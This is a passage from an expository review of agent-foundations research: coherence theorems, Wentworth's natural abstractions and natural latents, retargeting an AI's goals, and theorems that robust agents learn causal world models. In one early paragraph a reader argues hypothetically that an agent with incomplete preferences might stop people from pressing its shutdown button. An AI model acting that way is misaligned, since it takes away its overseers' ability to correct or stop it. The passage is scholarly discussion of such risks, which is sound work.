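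Petersen also examined trammelling, the worry that such an agent's past choices will gradually force it to behave as if its preferences were complete. A commenter on Thornley's post had suggested this, because an agent that remembers everything it has turned down has fewer and fewer open choices. Petersen considered agents who discover options they had not known about. Their choices stay as open as before unless new options appear, in which case some gaps in their preferences may close, but not all. For example, an agent may have to take either the best egg or the best album on offer, but it can still choose freely between those two. This limit on trammelling assumes transitive preferences and no chance events.

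One reader worked through the proofs and accepted them, but thought that Petersen had removed the worry only by definition. The reader argued that the agent picks one of its permissible plans at the start and then behaves exactly like an agent with complete preferences. If it picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it would prevent people from pressing it. Petersen's defense was that a hungry and thirsty mule that sets off toward the hay does not come to prefer hay to water by doing so.

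Both sides of the dispute are right, but about different observations. In a single run, a utility function can usually account for what the agent does. Over many runs from the same starting points, the agent may choose arbitrarily between A+ and B, and between A and B, while always choosing A+ over A. No utility function over those outcomes would produce that pattern. An engineer worried about one deployed system has more reason to care about the single run.

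### The theorem of 2024

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a result that doesn't involve trades or money pumps. It concerns a system that sees the whole state of its environment, knows exactly where each action leads, and values only the final state. Suppose the system can reach either X or Y from each of two positions, and it chooses X from one and Y from the other. Its behavior can be optimal only if the final outcomes of those two choices are equally valuable.

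This constraint is severe for the agent with the egg and the album. Suppose it follows the veto rule up to the last step. It won't swap the album (B) for A+, or A+ for the album, so A+ and B must have equal value. By the same reasoning, A and B must have equal value. The agent's behavior is therefore optimal only if the dollar is worthless. The proof begins with a simpler case, a system that always stays where it is, whatever else it could reach. This extends the behavior of the 2019 pizza agent to all options, and it is optimal only if every outcome is equally good.

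The theorem also applies to imperfect systems. If a system falls short of the best achievable value by at most ε, an inconsistent choice between two outcomes implies that their values differ by at most about ε. In the example, A+ and A could then differ by about 2ε.

But it doesn't supply the theorem that Thornley said was missing. As a commenter objected, it assumes values over outcomes from the start, whereas coherence theorems were supposed to derive them from the agent's preferences. It replaces the premise that the agent avoids dominated strategies with the much stronger premise that the agent performs optimally by some fixed standard. Wentworth explained that he now framed the issue differently. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, if only one that rewards each action as the system takes it. But a system that carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximizes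 a utility function over things far away from it, and he considered that a substantial restriction.

The proof fails if the system can't observe the whole state, and Wentworth and Lorell did not attempt that case. It also places no constraint on behavior when different routes never lead to the same end state, for instance because the final state includes a permanent record of everything the system did. Steve Byrnes pointed out that any behavior is then optimal for reaching the state it leads to.

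### What selection adds

Avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing expected utility only if preferences are complete, and the argument for completeness assumes that an agent ignores the options it has turned down or can't foresee what it will be offered. The independence axiom also needs an argument. Wentworth's contract argument produces a ranking of pizzas, but not a rule for choosing among gambles on pizzas. When a reader asked how the argument handled independence, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much.

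Selection can produce complete preferences in a different way, because training usually assigns a single number to each outcome, and any two numbers can be compared. Suppose A+ earns 101 points and the album 90. An agent that tosses a coin between them averages 95.5, so training will favor one that always takes A+. If the album earns 100.5, tossing the coin lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, and training may leave the agent's preferences incomplete, just as it may leave the forecaster's notes too coarse. The pressure toward completeness comes from the score, so it would exist even if nobody offered the agent a trade that made it worse off by its own standards.

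A score that depends on how an outcome is reached need not have this effect. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an agent that copies a profit-maximizing trader but makes no trade when the trader would break the law. This agent also maximizes a utility function, but one that covers its actions as well as their results. The post treats the choice between such agents and ones that care only about outcomes as a matter of cost and competition. Outcomes are often easier to score. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day, while courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal.

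Developers could also select for coherence deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing whether a finite set of a model's choices satisfies the axioms of a given notion of rationality, and training the model to reduce the violations. If the violations fall to zero, the choices fit that notion without anyone specifying a utility function. But a model made coherent this way would not be evidence that ordinary training also produces coherence.

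## Wentworth's move to natural abstractions, 2021–2025

Wentworth worked mainly on natural abstractions in this period and spent little time proving selection theorems. Natural abstractions are high-level summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", that many different minds should arrive at. *The Plan* put this subject first in 2021 because every question about agents that Wentworth started from led him to it. For example, to tell whether a network contains an agent, one must first decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and physics doesn't define that boundary. Specifying human values raises a similar problem, because people care about trees and cars, which don't appear in a physicist's basic description of the world either.

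In his May 2022 interview with AXRP, Wentworth also raised the puzzle of how babies learn words from so few examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a learner that worked by elimination would need about 2^1,000,000 labeled examples, while a baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore start with a fairly short list of things a word could refer to, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from.

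Wentworth also said in the interview that a system can perform well without natural concepts. It could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still act optimally, though its internals would look like noise. He expected selection for broad and robust solutions to rule out such systems. He kept abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, separate from modularity, which concerns the structure of the system. Without that distinction, the claim that selection makes a system's structure reflect the world's would be trivial. He did not say that he was giving up on selection theorems.

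### Theory ahead of practice

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth disclosed that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. A year in, he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower. He called this a potential red flag, because it can mean that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the deviation was too small to worry about yet.

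Wentworth did not get the efficient algorithms he had hoped to have by mid-2022. He and Jeffery Andrade both tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It seems a good test because viewers soon pick out objects such as the glider, a five-cell pattern that crawls across the grid. The attempts basically failed. Another experiment, on "local" abstractions in an image-generating network, worked quite well. Wentworth later explained that this was a small network for handwritten digits and that his standard for success was low, since he only needed to move something in the image in a natural way. He had not written up either experiment, so readers could not tell whether the Game of Life attempts failed because of the algorithms or because of the theory.

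The 2022 update also changed the plan's immediate goal. Learning human values remained the long-term aim, but Wentworth now wanted to find out first which goals an AI's internal concepts can easily express. Human values and corrigibility were two candidates. Because this question is about abstraction, the change weakened, at least in the short term, the original case for selection theorems, which rested on specifying human values.

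### What became of selection theorems

Wentworth's clearest statement on the subject is in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which divides the medium-term work into two "prongs". The first, his main focus for years, is to identify which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. The second is to identify which internal structures trained and evolved systems tend to share. He wrote that he "had previously framed that prong in terms of 'selection theorems'" and had thought other people could probably pursue it in parallel.

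His best guess was now that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for the second prong, but he was less sure about its formulas. The learning coefficient generalizes the Bayesian information criterion, an older method of comparing statistical models that he considered a poor approximation. But the older method fails mainly for models with many parameters, where the new theory is supposed to do better. Wentworth had therefore stopped using the name and left much of the work to others, though he still thought the question important. The singular learning theory researchers Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later gave it a similar priority, arguing in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment depends on understanding how structure in the data shapes structure in trained models.

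Wentworth hoped that the two prongs would meet in a "grand theorem", according to which structures inside a system under selection tend to "sync up" with natural abstractions in its environment. This would in effect be a selection theorem. An investigator could use it to work out which parts of a network to treat as units and what those units refer to.

He needed this because he thought researchers were choosing their units for convenience. Many treat single neurons, or directions in the space of neuron activity, as carriers of concepts, then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth compared this to a manager who divides a project among teams before learning how the work divides. The teams agree to consult each other only about office space, so when the team that tests widgets installs a machine that shakes the whole building, nobody objects because it doesn't affect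 who gets which office.

Wentworth had made a similar mistake some years earlier, when he took a set of equations for how *E. coli* follows sugar and searched them for a simple probabilistic model that the bacterium might be using. The search was extremely unstable numerically because his definition of a world model didn't narrow down the possibilities nearly enough. He concluded that the definition left out some constraint, perhaps that the model's variables correspond to things in the environment. The same difficulty would affect a selection theorem, because proving that the bacterium has a world model would not show which of the many candidates it is.

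Wentworth planned to use a finished theory to "retarget the search" by finding the process inside an AI that looks for ways to achieve its goal and replacing that goal with a better one, written in the AI's own concepts. He didn't expect shared concepts to make AI safe without such a step, and he gave only about a 10 percent chance that ordinary training on human feedback would be enough. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI that fits their ratings perfectly will learn those mistakes too.

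### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's first main result takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player mishears it 10 percent of the time. After *n* steps, the message is right with probability

(1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2,

which is 90 percent after one step and 50.6 percent after twenty. The last player might as well guess.

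In general, no player can know more about the original message than the previous player passed on, so the amount of information never rises along the line. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. From then on, each step preserves practically everything that is left. The steps in between must therefore conserve almost perfectly any information that remains relevant at a great distance.

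Wentworth applied this to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbors, so any influence spreads outward through a series of nested shells. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only facts that help to predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A superintelligence with the slightest uncertainty about the starting conditions would have to rely on the same few numbers as a human physicist. This argument for shared concepts depends on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the design of the mind.

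The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify how far away is far enough. That distance can also depend on direction. If a house broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons* from a directional antenna, a narrow cone of air carries the whole episode while the air on the other side of the house carries none. But Wentworth thought the biggest weakness of his mathematics before natural latents was its handling of approximation, since almost nothing in the real world is conserved perfectly.

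### Natural latents

*Natural Latents: The Math*, from the end of 2023, introduced a framework that does allow for approximation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later simplified it. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that a mind can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable, meaning something the mind infers instead of observing. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
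- Redundancy: X₁ and X₂ are each enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁.

In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error is the number of bits X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and the redundancy error is the remaining uncertainty about Λ.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and at the outset every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two batches are related, because 700 heads in the first batch make about 700 likely in the second. Given the bias, however, they are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also reveals the bias of a roughly fair coin to within about

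√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.016,

so redundancy holds to that precision. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) makes the same argument for two batches of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. With one flip in each batch, the argument fails. The flips are still related, since a head on the first raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3, but a single flip reveals far too little about the bias. No natural latent exists in that case, even to a good approximation.

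The precision of Λ matters even with 1,000 flips. Suppose Λ records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. One batch then leaves only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Λ. But the batches still share about 1 bit once Λ is known, down from about 3.9, because biases of 0.61 and 0.69 fall in the same tenth and produce clearly different numbers of heads. If Λ records the bias to the nearest hundredth, it accounts for nearly everything the batches share, but one batch leaves more than 2 bits of uncertainty about it. With more flips, the shared information grows but the errors need not, so the approximation improves relative to the amount of information shared.

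Wentworth and Lorell also used a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy. Under this version, someone who has seen one batch must learn almost nothing more about Λ from the other, but a batch need not determine Λ. The exact bias misses this looser standard by about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that whenever a latent meets the looser standard, some latent meets the stricter one about equally well. They then announced their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one of its steps turned out to be invalid and they could not repair it. They published a new proof on August 11, 2026.

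### What the theorems guarantee about translation

The central theorem is that if a latent variable Λ satisfies mediation and another, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, and redundancy means that Λ′ can be worked out from either of them alone. If Λ′ could still vary with Λ fixed, X₁ would carry information about X₂ through Λ′, and the two would not be independent. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

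Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem by asking whether a batch of 1,000 coin flips came up mostly heads. Two batches from the same coin nearly always give the same answer, and only a coin close to fair leaves any doubt. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the answer doesn't determine the bias, because "mostly heads" could describe a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

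The theorem applies to translation between two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about both batches and each have a concept satisfying mediation. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's concept determines it, whatever else Bob's contains. For example, if Bob always thinks of the coin's bias together with the result of an unrelated die roll, Alice can ignore the die. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his concept, or the whole second batch, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from either batch alone, which is what redundancy requires.

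With an approximate natural latent, the translation can be rough. Suppose Alice sorts coins into the ranges 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, while Bob draws his boundaries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Most of Bob's ranges overlap two of Alice's, so knowing which of his ranges a coin is in leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about which of hers it is in. The theorem's upper bound on that uncertainty is about 1.5 bits here, out of the 3.3 bits in Alice's concept.

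The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must divide what they observe into the same two parts, and Bob's concept must account for everything that connects those parts. The theorems still hold approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they can fail when the two minds' predictions differ slightly. That is a serious limitation if Bob is an AI that predicts better than people do. A natural latent must also exist, and an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It provides no method for finding the translation or for choosing which of a network's many signals to translate.

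The theorems also don't involve selection. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect selected systems to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that satisfies mediation, so selection should favor it where a system has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel, much like the forecaster in the gooder regulator theorem, who writes as short a note as possible. A natural latent also contains the most information that satisfies redundancy, so selection should favor it in systems that must keep working when some of their inputs are missing or wrong. Both reasons are plausible, but the grand theorem would have to prove them.

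### The image editor

Once the theory could handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn it into a product. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes three to four months of work on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head, for example, without disturbing the rest of the picture. They tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping at least to learn something if it failed. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, where a good theory might let a simulator find its own high-level summaries, but this produced nothing notable.

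By then Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a general approach to alignment. In 2022 he had given a 40 percent chance that researchers would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of neural networks. In 2021 he had thought a good outcome more likely than not, but he now put the chance definitely below 50 percent. He and Lorell planned to do more of the work themselves and estimated they would need to become three to four times as productive.

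One commenter on the 2024 update worried that further theoretical results would matter little if the theory couldn't produce results in deep learning. Wentworth replied that moving from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected, and that he worried more that findings about today's networks would not apply to tomorrow's. His reply is a reason to want a general theory, but not evidence that this one is correct. The theorems do not depend on the editor, but the claim that natural latents correspond to human concepts inside trained networks needs experimental support, and after three years his own experiments had provided very little.

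Readers also questioned the choice of image networks over language models. Wentworth argued that text consists of symbols far removed from the things they describe, so a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" reveals little about actual humans and dogs. He thought pixels had a simpler relationship to physical objects. One reader thought the reverse, because an image is a messy projection of a scene, while text maps much more directly onto concepts people understand. Another saw no need to choose, because basic questions such as when networks become modular probably have the same answer for both. Wentworth replied that he wanted to understand how raw observations are turned into concepts, and that much of that work is already done in text.

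### Toy cases and scattered values

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the first extended critique, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, in March 2023. It dealt with the earlier mathematics, since natural latents did not appear until about nine months later.

Later critics responded to the work on natural latents. One reader of the 2025 update thought that Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, when they should have studied many particular words and concepts first. The reader argued that this led them to lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another reader saw a better understanding of "some extremely toy cases" but doubted that a definitive theory of concepts was anywhere near. This reader compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking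 for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

The update concedes part of this, calling natural latents a "foothold" and listing what they leave out. They can indicate which variables belong in a high-level description, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but not the laws that relate those variables or a good format for representing them. Wentworth wondered why so many technical descriptions are diagrams of connected parts, such as circuit drawings. One commenter suggested the reason is that people can't keep track of more than a few interacting causes. Methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C because of a vast number of molecular interactions, which nobody tries to diagram. If the commenter is right, some familiar abstractions reflect the limits of human minds as well as the structure of the world, and an AI with different limits need not share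 them.

Human values may be another exception. The reader who wanted more study of particular words also argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not find them natural. The theorems are consistent with this, because they guarantee translation only for concepts that explain how observable things are related, and they don't show that "love" is such a concept.

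The reader who had criticized the toy cases also objected to the plan to retarget the search, arguing that a mind's values are spread through its habits, principles and ways of understanding things, so replacing them with something precise would be about as hard as building a new mind. Another commenter replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had entirely different goals, and that the plans they come up with are not much worse than the ones they make for their actual goals. A mind that solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones also has to redirect its planning constantly, so someone who could get inside that process might be able to point it at a new goal.

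The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of thought but not for a lifetime. Suppose a person will live alone on an island for 50 years, and someone edits them to work on one hard problem in number theory. Eventually the person will ask why they are doing this. An edit that prevented such questions would probably also ruin them as a mathematician, because solving the problem requires continually asking which questions are worth pursuing. After a few hours of looking for ways around this, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but still thought that human values would be a much harder target.

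The disagreement concerns the result Wentworth most wanted from selection theorems in 2021, that systems which behave like agents contain a separate part for their goals. Natural latents don't address this result. They might show how to write a goal in an AI's concepts, but retargeting also requires the AI to have a separate part where that goal can be inserted.

### Interfaces under selection pressure

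By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell were again working on the second prong, now called "mind-first". The idea is to train different networks on data from the physical world, find out what they all represent, and use that to learn about natural abstractions in the world. Ideally, researchers would learn how training stores structure in a network before they knew what the structure was. The 2025 update describes this area as wide open. As an example of the type of result they wanted, it cites *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, but warns that the sketch is not well developed and probably takes the wrong approach.

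In the sketch, a training process designs two electronic components connected in a row, which together must pass on a binary signal unchanged. At the input, anything below 1.2 volts counts as a 0 and anything above 3.5 volts as a 1. Training could produce any code for the wire between the components. It might represent a 1 by middling voltages (2.6 to 3.8) and a 0 by extreme ones (below 0.5 or above 4.6). Such a code would be strange, but it would work as long as both components used it.

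Once the code is fixed, any version of the first component that produces it will work with any version of the second that reads it. The number of working designs is therefore the product of the two separate counts, and its logarithm is a sum:

log N = log N₁ + log N₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's educated guess is that training ends up with a code that brings this total close to its maximum. Allowing a wider range of voltages on the wire makes the first component easier to design and the second harder. Suppose a narrow range permits 100 designs for the first component and 900 for the second, a medium range 500 for each, and a wide range 700 and 200. Multiplying each pair gives totals of 90,000, 250,000 and 140,000, so Wentworth and Lorell would expect training to end up with the medium range.

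This is again a claim about how selection shapes internal structure. Unlike the modularity project's formula for broad basins, it has a term for each component and depends on what passes between them. But the sketch assumes the division into two components, so it can't explain why a trained network would have separate parts. It also assumes that training favors whatever result the largest number of parameter settings can achieve, which is doubtful for a search that moves in small steps.

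A commenter raised a further problem. Real tasks are so demanding that a network eventually uses almost all its spare capacity, if only to memorize a few more training examples, so very few parameter settings will perform equally well on everything. Some freedom always remains, but it is uninformative. For instance, 500 interchangeable neurons can be put in any order, whatever the network has learned. The commenter proposed instead counting the settings that work for each input separately. For example, the parameters that store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can take almost any value when the input has nothing to do with Paris. Recording which parameters are free on which inputs might let an investigator locate individual facts and skills inside a network.

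## Theorems that general agents contain world models, 2024–2025

Researchers at Google DeepMind who were not part of Wentworth's program proved the theorems closest to what he wanted on world models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that performs well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In 2025 they and two coauthors, David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proved a companion result about agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Such agents must have learned to predict what their actions will do, and an outsider can recover these predictions by watching which actions they choose.

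Neither paper cites the 2021 proposal. Each cites Wentworth once, for *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, and only to note that Conant and Ashby's regulator may respond to everything in the same way. But people who followed the program soon counted the work as part of it. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong post written during a fellowship in agent foundations, describes the first theorem as a real advance for the selection theorems agenda. One of the paper's authors thanked the writer and promised to point people to the post. In 2026 Nayebi proved versions with weaker assumptions, in a paper that cites both earlier ones and uses Wentworth's term in its title.

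### Adapting to a changed environment

A causal model consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each effect given its causes. It therefore contains more than correlations. For example, if a road is usually icy on nights when the gritting truck stays in, that correlation is enough to predict ice when the truck is parked, but predicting what would happen if someone locked the truck in its garage requires a causal model.

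Suppose an agent predicts each evening whether the road will be icy or clear the next morning, and earns a point when it is right. The road freezes with probability 0.7 if the truck stays in and 0.1 if it goes out. An investigator knows how the agent earns points but knows neither probability.

The investigator announces a change. With probability *q* someone will lock the truck in, and otherwise someone will clear the road by hand before morning. The chance of ice is now 0.7*q*. An optimal agent predicts "clear" when this is below 0.5 and "icy" when it is above, so it switches at

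*q* = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714.

By trying different values of *q*, the investigator finds the switch, divides 0.5 by 0.714 and recovers the 0.7. A similar test with the truck sent out gives 0.1. Since the two numbers differ, the truck must affect the ice. The investigator then leaves the truck alone. If the agent's predictions now imply a 40 percent chance of ice, the truck must stay in on half of all nights, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The general proof works backward in the same way, from whatever affects the score directly to its causes, and then to their causes.

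For an optimal agent, Richens and Everitt proved that this procedure recovers the whole causal model of everything that influences the score, under three main conditions:

- The agent adapts to every *local intervention*, meaning a change to a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. It also adapts to random mixtures of these changes.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that the score depends on.
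- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. The deep cellar fails this condition, because leaving the heating off is always best.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not the expected score.

Unlike the gooder regulator theorem, this one has a version for imperfect agents. Suppose the agent sometimes makes the worse prediction, but only when this lowers its average score by at most 0.02 points. It may then switch anywhere between *q* = 0.700 and *q* = 0.729, and the investigator's estimate of the 0.7 will be off by at most about 0.014. Richens and Everitt proved that errors grow in proportion to the permitted loss, or regret, when it is small, though weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that an approximate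 causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies.

The theorem implies that no training method can produce an agent that copes with every change if the training data can't distinguish between different causal explanations. For example, records of ordinary nights might show only that ice and a parked truck go together. The truck might prevent ice when it is out, or the driver might stay home when the road is already icy. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods can learn causal models even when the data do suffice.

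The LessWrong summary objects that real agents aren't told what has changed and have to find out through their senses. The paper's author replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have learned the causal model. The reply is valid, but it covers few agents. An agent that observes nothing before predicting can't know that the truck is locked in tonight, however well it understands ice, so it will sometimes have high regret and the theorem won't apply to it.

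### Decisions with consequences

The condition on the agent's decision excludes most of what people call agents, including any robot whose actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt assumed it mainly to simplify their proofs and expected that others could remove it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and applied their results to sequential decisions under partial observability, where the agent sees only signals of the environment's state.

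In the road example, suppose a prediction of ice brings out the truck. The prediction then affects the ice, and so its own chance of being right. But the investigator can still keep the truck locked up regardless of what the agent predicts, so that the prediction no longer affects the ice, and then look for the switch as before.

In the shorter paper *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a case with the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1. The score is meant to be the logical AND of the decision and the outcome, but the arithmetic fits only a score for matching the outcome. Under AND, one of the two decisions would never do worse than the other, so an optimal agent could always choose it, and its choices would reveal nothing.

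The shorter paper also shows how to learn about a shared environment from one robust agent's choices. Two agents cooperate for a common score, and the second can see a signal that the first can't. An investigator recovers the causal model from the first agent's choices, finds that the signal is irrelevant to the score, and can then use the model to work out the best policy for the second agent.

The algorithm in that paper works only if the agent is perfectly optimal, and it doesn't recover the probabilities of the decision's direct effects, such as how often a prediction of ice brings out the truck.

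### Many goals in one environment

The theorem that Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 is about the direct effects of actions. The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always observes which state it is in. The environment has no built-in reward. The agent receives a goal and chooses each action based on that goal and the history so far.

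The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of such sub-goals, and its length is the goal depth. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several lists. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger, can follow either of two lists, each of depth 3.

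Richens and colleagues call an agent bounded if, for every composite goal of depth *n* or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best achievable probability of success).

They call δ the failure rate, but it is a normalized regret, like Nayebi's. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 needs to achieve it only 45 percent of the time.

### The switching point

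Suppose a robot pulls a stiff door, and each pull opens it with probability P = 0.3. An investigator who doesn't know P gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 50 pulls, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than *k* times. The robot can always get back to the door eventually after each pull, so its chance of success depends only on the door and the button it presses.

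When *k* is 14, the red option succeeds 44.7 percent of the time and blue 55.3 percent. When *k* is 15, red succeeds 56.9 percent of the time and blue 43.1 percent. A perfect robot therefore switches from blue to red at *k* = 15, and the investigator estimates P as 15/50 = 0.3. In general, the switch comes at the median number of openings, which always differs from 50P by at most one. The estimate improves with more pulls because an error of one then matters less.

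An imperfect robot may press the wrong button, but only when that option is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the other. If *X* is the number of openings, it follows that at the switch both P(*X* ≤ *k*) and P(*X* ≥ *k*) are at least

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The switch therefore can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. To turn this into a distance, the proof uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average. The button adds one sub-goal and each pull adds two, getting to the door to pull it and then seeing the required result. So 50 pulls make a goal of depth 101. For any depth *n*, the error in the estimate of P is at most

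√(2P(1 − P)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and *n* = 101, the error bound is about 0.07 when δ is 0.1 and about 0.2 when δ is 0.9. So even if a robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on some goals, its behavior still gives a rough estimate of how often the door opens.

The bound is also loose. With a δ of 0.1, the robot can't press the wrong button even at 14 or 15, so it has to switch at exactly 15 and the estimate has no error. With a δ of 0.9, it can switch anywhere from 11 to 19, which gives estimates between 0.22 and 0.38. The largest possible error is then 0.08, well under half the bound.

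For a fixed δ, halving the bound takes about four times the depth. If δ is close to zero, the error shrinks faster, roughly as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√*n* and one proportional to 1/*n*.

The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. Suppose each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the handle. In 50 pulls the handle will most likely never break, so even a perfect robot bets on "at most *k* breakages" for every *k* from 0 up, and the investigator estimates the risk as zero. The error is only 0.001, but that is the entire risk. To distinguish the risk from zero by this method, the investigator would need at least 693 pulls, which means a goal depth of 1,387.

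### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 in the same paper is about myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect myopic agent cannot be used to bound the probability of any single transition.

Suppose two levers are equally likely to open a door. A myopic agent that always pulls the left lever is optimal whether the levers work 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. An observer can infer that the left lever is at least as good as the right one, but not how good either is. More generally, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. The bacterium that always swims on would also be optimal if swimming found sugar with probability 0.02 and tumbling with probability 0.01.

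Goals with a few steps don't reveal much either. At depth 3, the bound for P = 0.3 is about 0.46, even for a perfect agent.

The result depends on the type of goal as well as on how far ahead the agent looks. The forecaster in the gooder regulator theorem also makes one decision at a time, but it has to be precise because the odds vary. The agent that predicts ice makes a single decision, and the investigator gets the same precision by varying *q*. The myopic goals in the 2025 paper are all-or-nothing, with no odds to vary. Longer goals make up for this because the investigator can vary how many successes a goal requires.

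### Recovering a model from simulated agents

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues used a simpler procedure, which compares runs of failures with runs of successes. Suppose the robot can aim for either ten failed pulls in a row or *k* successful ones. If P = 0.3, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 2.8 percent, compared with 9 percent for two successes and 2.7 percent for three. The robot therefore switches to aiming for failures at *k* = 3, and the procedure estimates P as about 0.28.

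The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from records of random behavior between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. Each agent built an explicit model of the environment from its record and planned with that model, but the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some conditions.

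| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error at first, then made almost no difference, probably because the agents' own models were wrong. In 10,000 random steps, an agent gets about 100 tries at each of the 100 combinations of state and action. If the true probability of an outcome is 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained. Asking such an agent about deeper goals gives a more precise picture of its mistaken beliefs but can't correct them.

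Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked. When Richens and colleagues compared goal depths at which agents had the same average regret, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is consistent with the theorem. This is encouraging because no real agent will be competent at every goal of a given depth.

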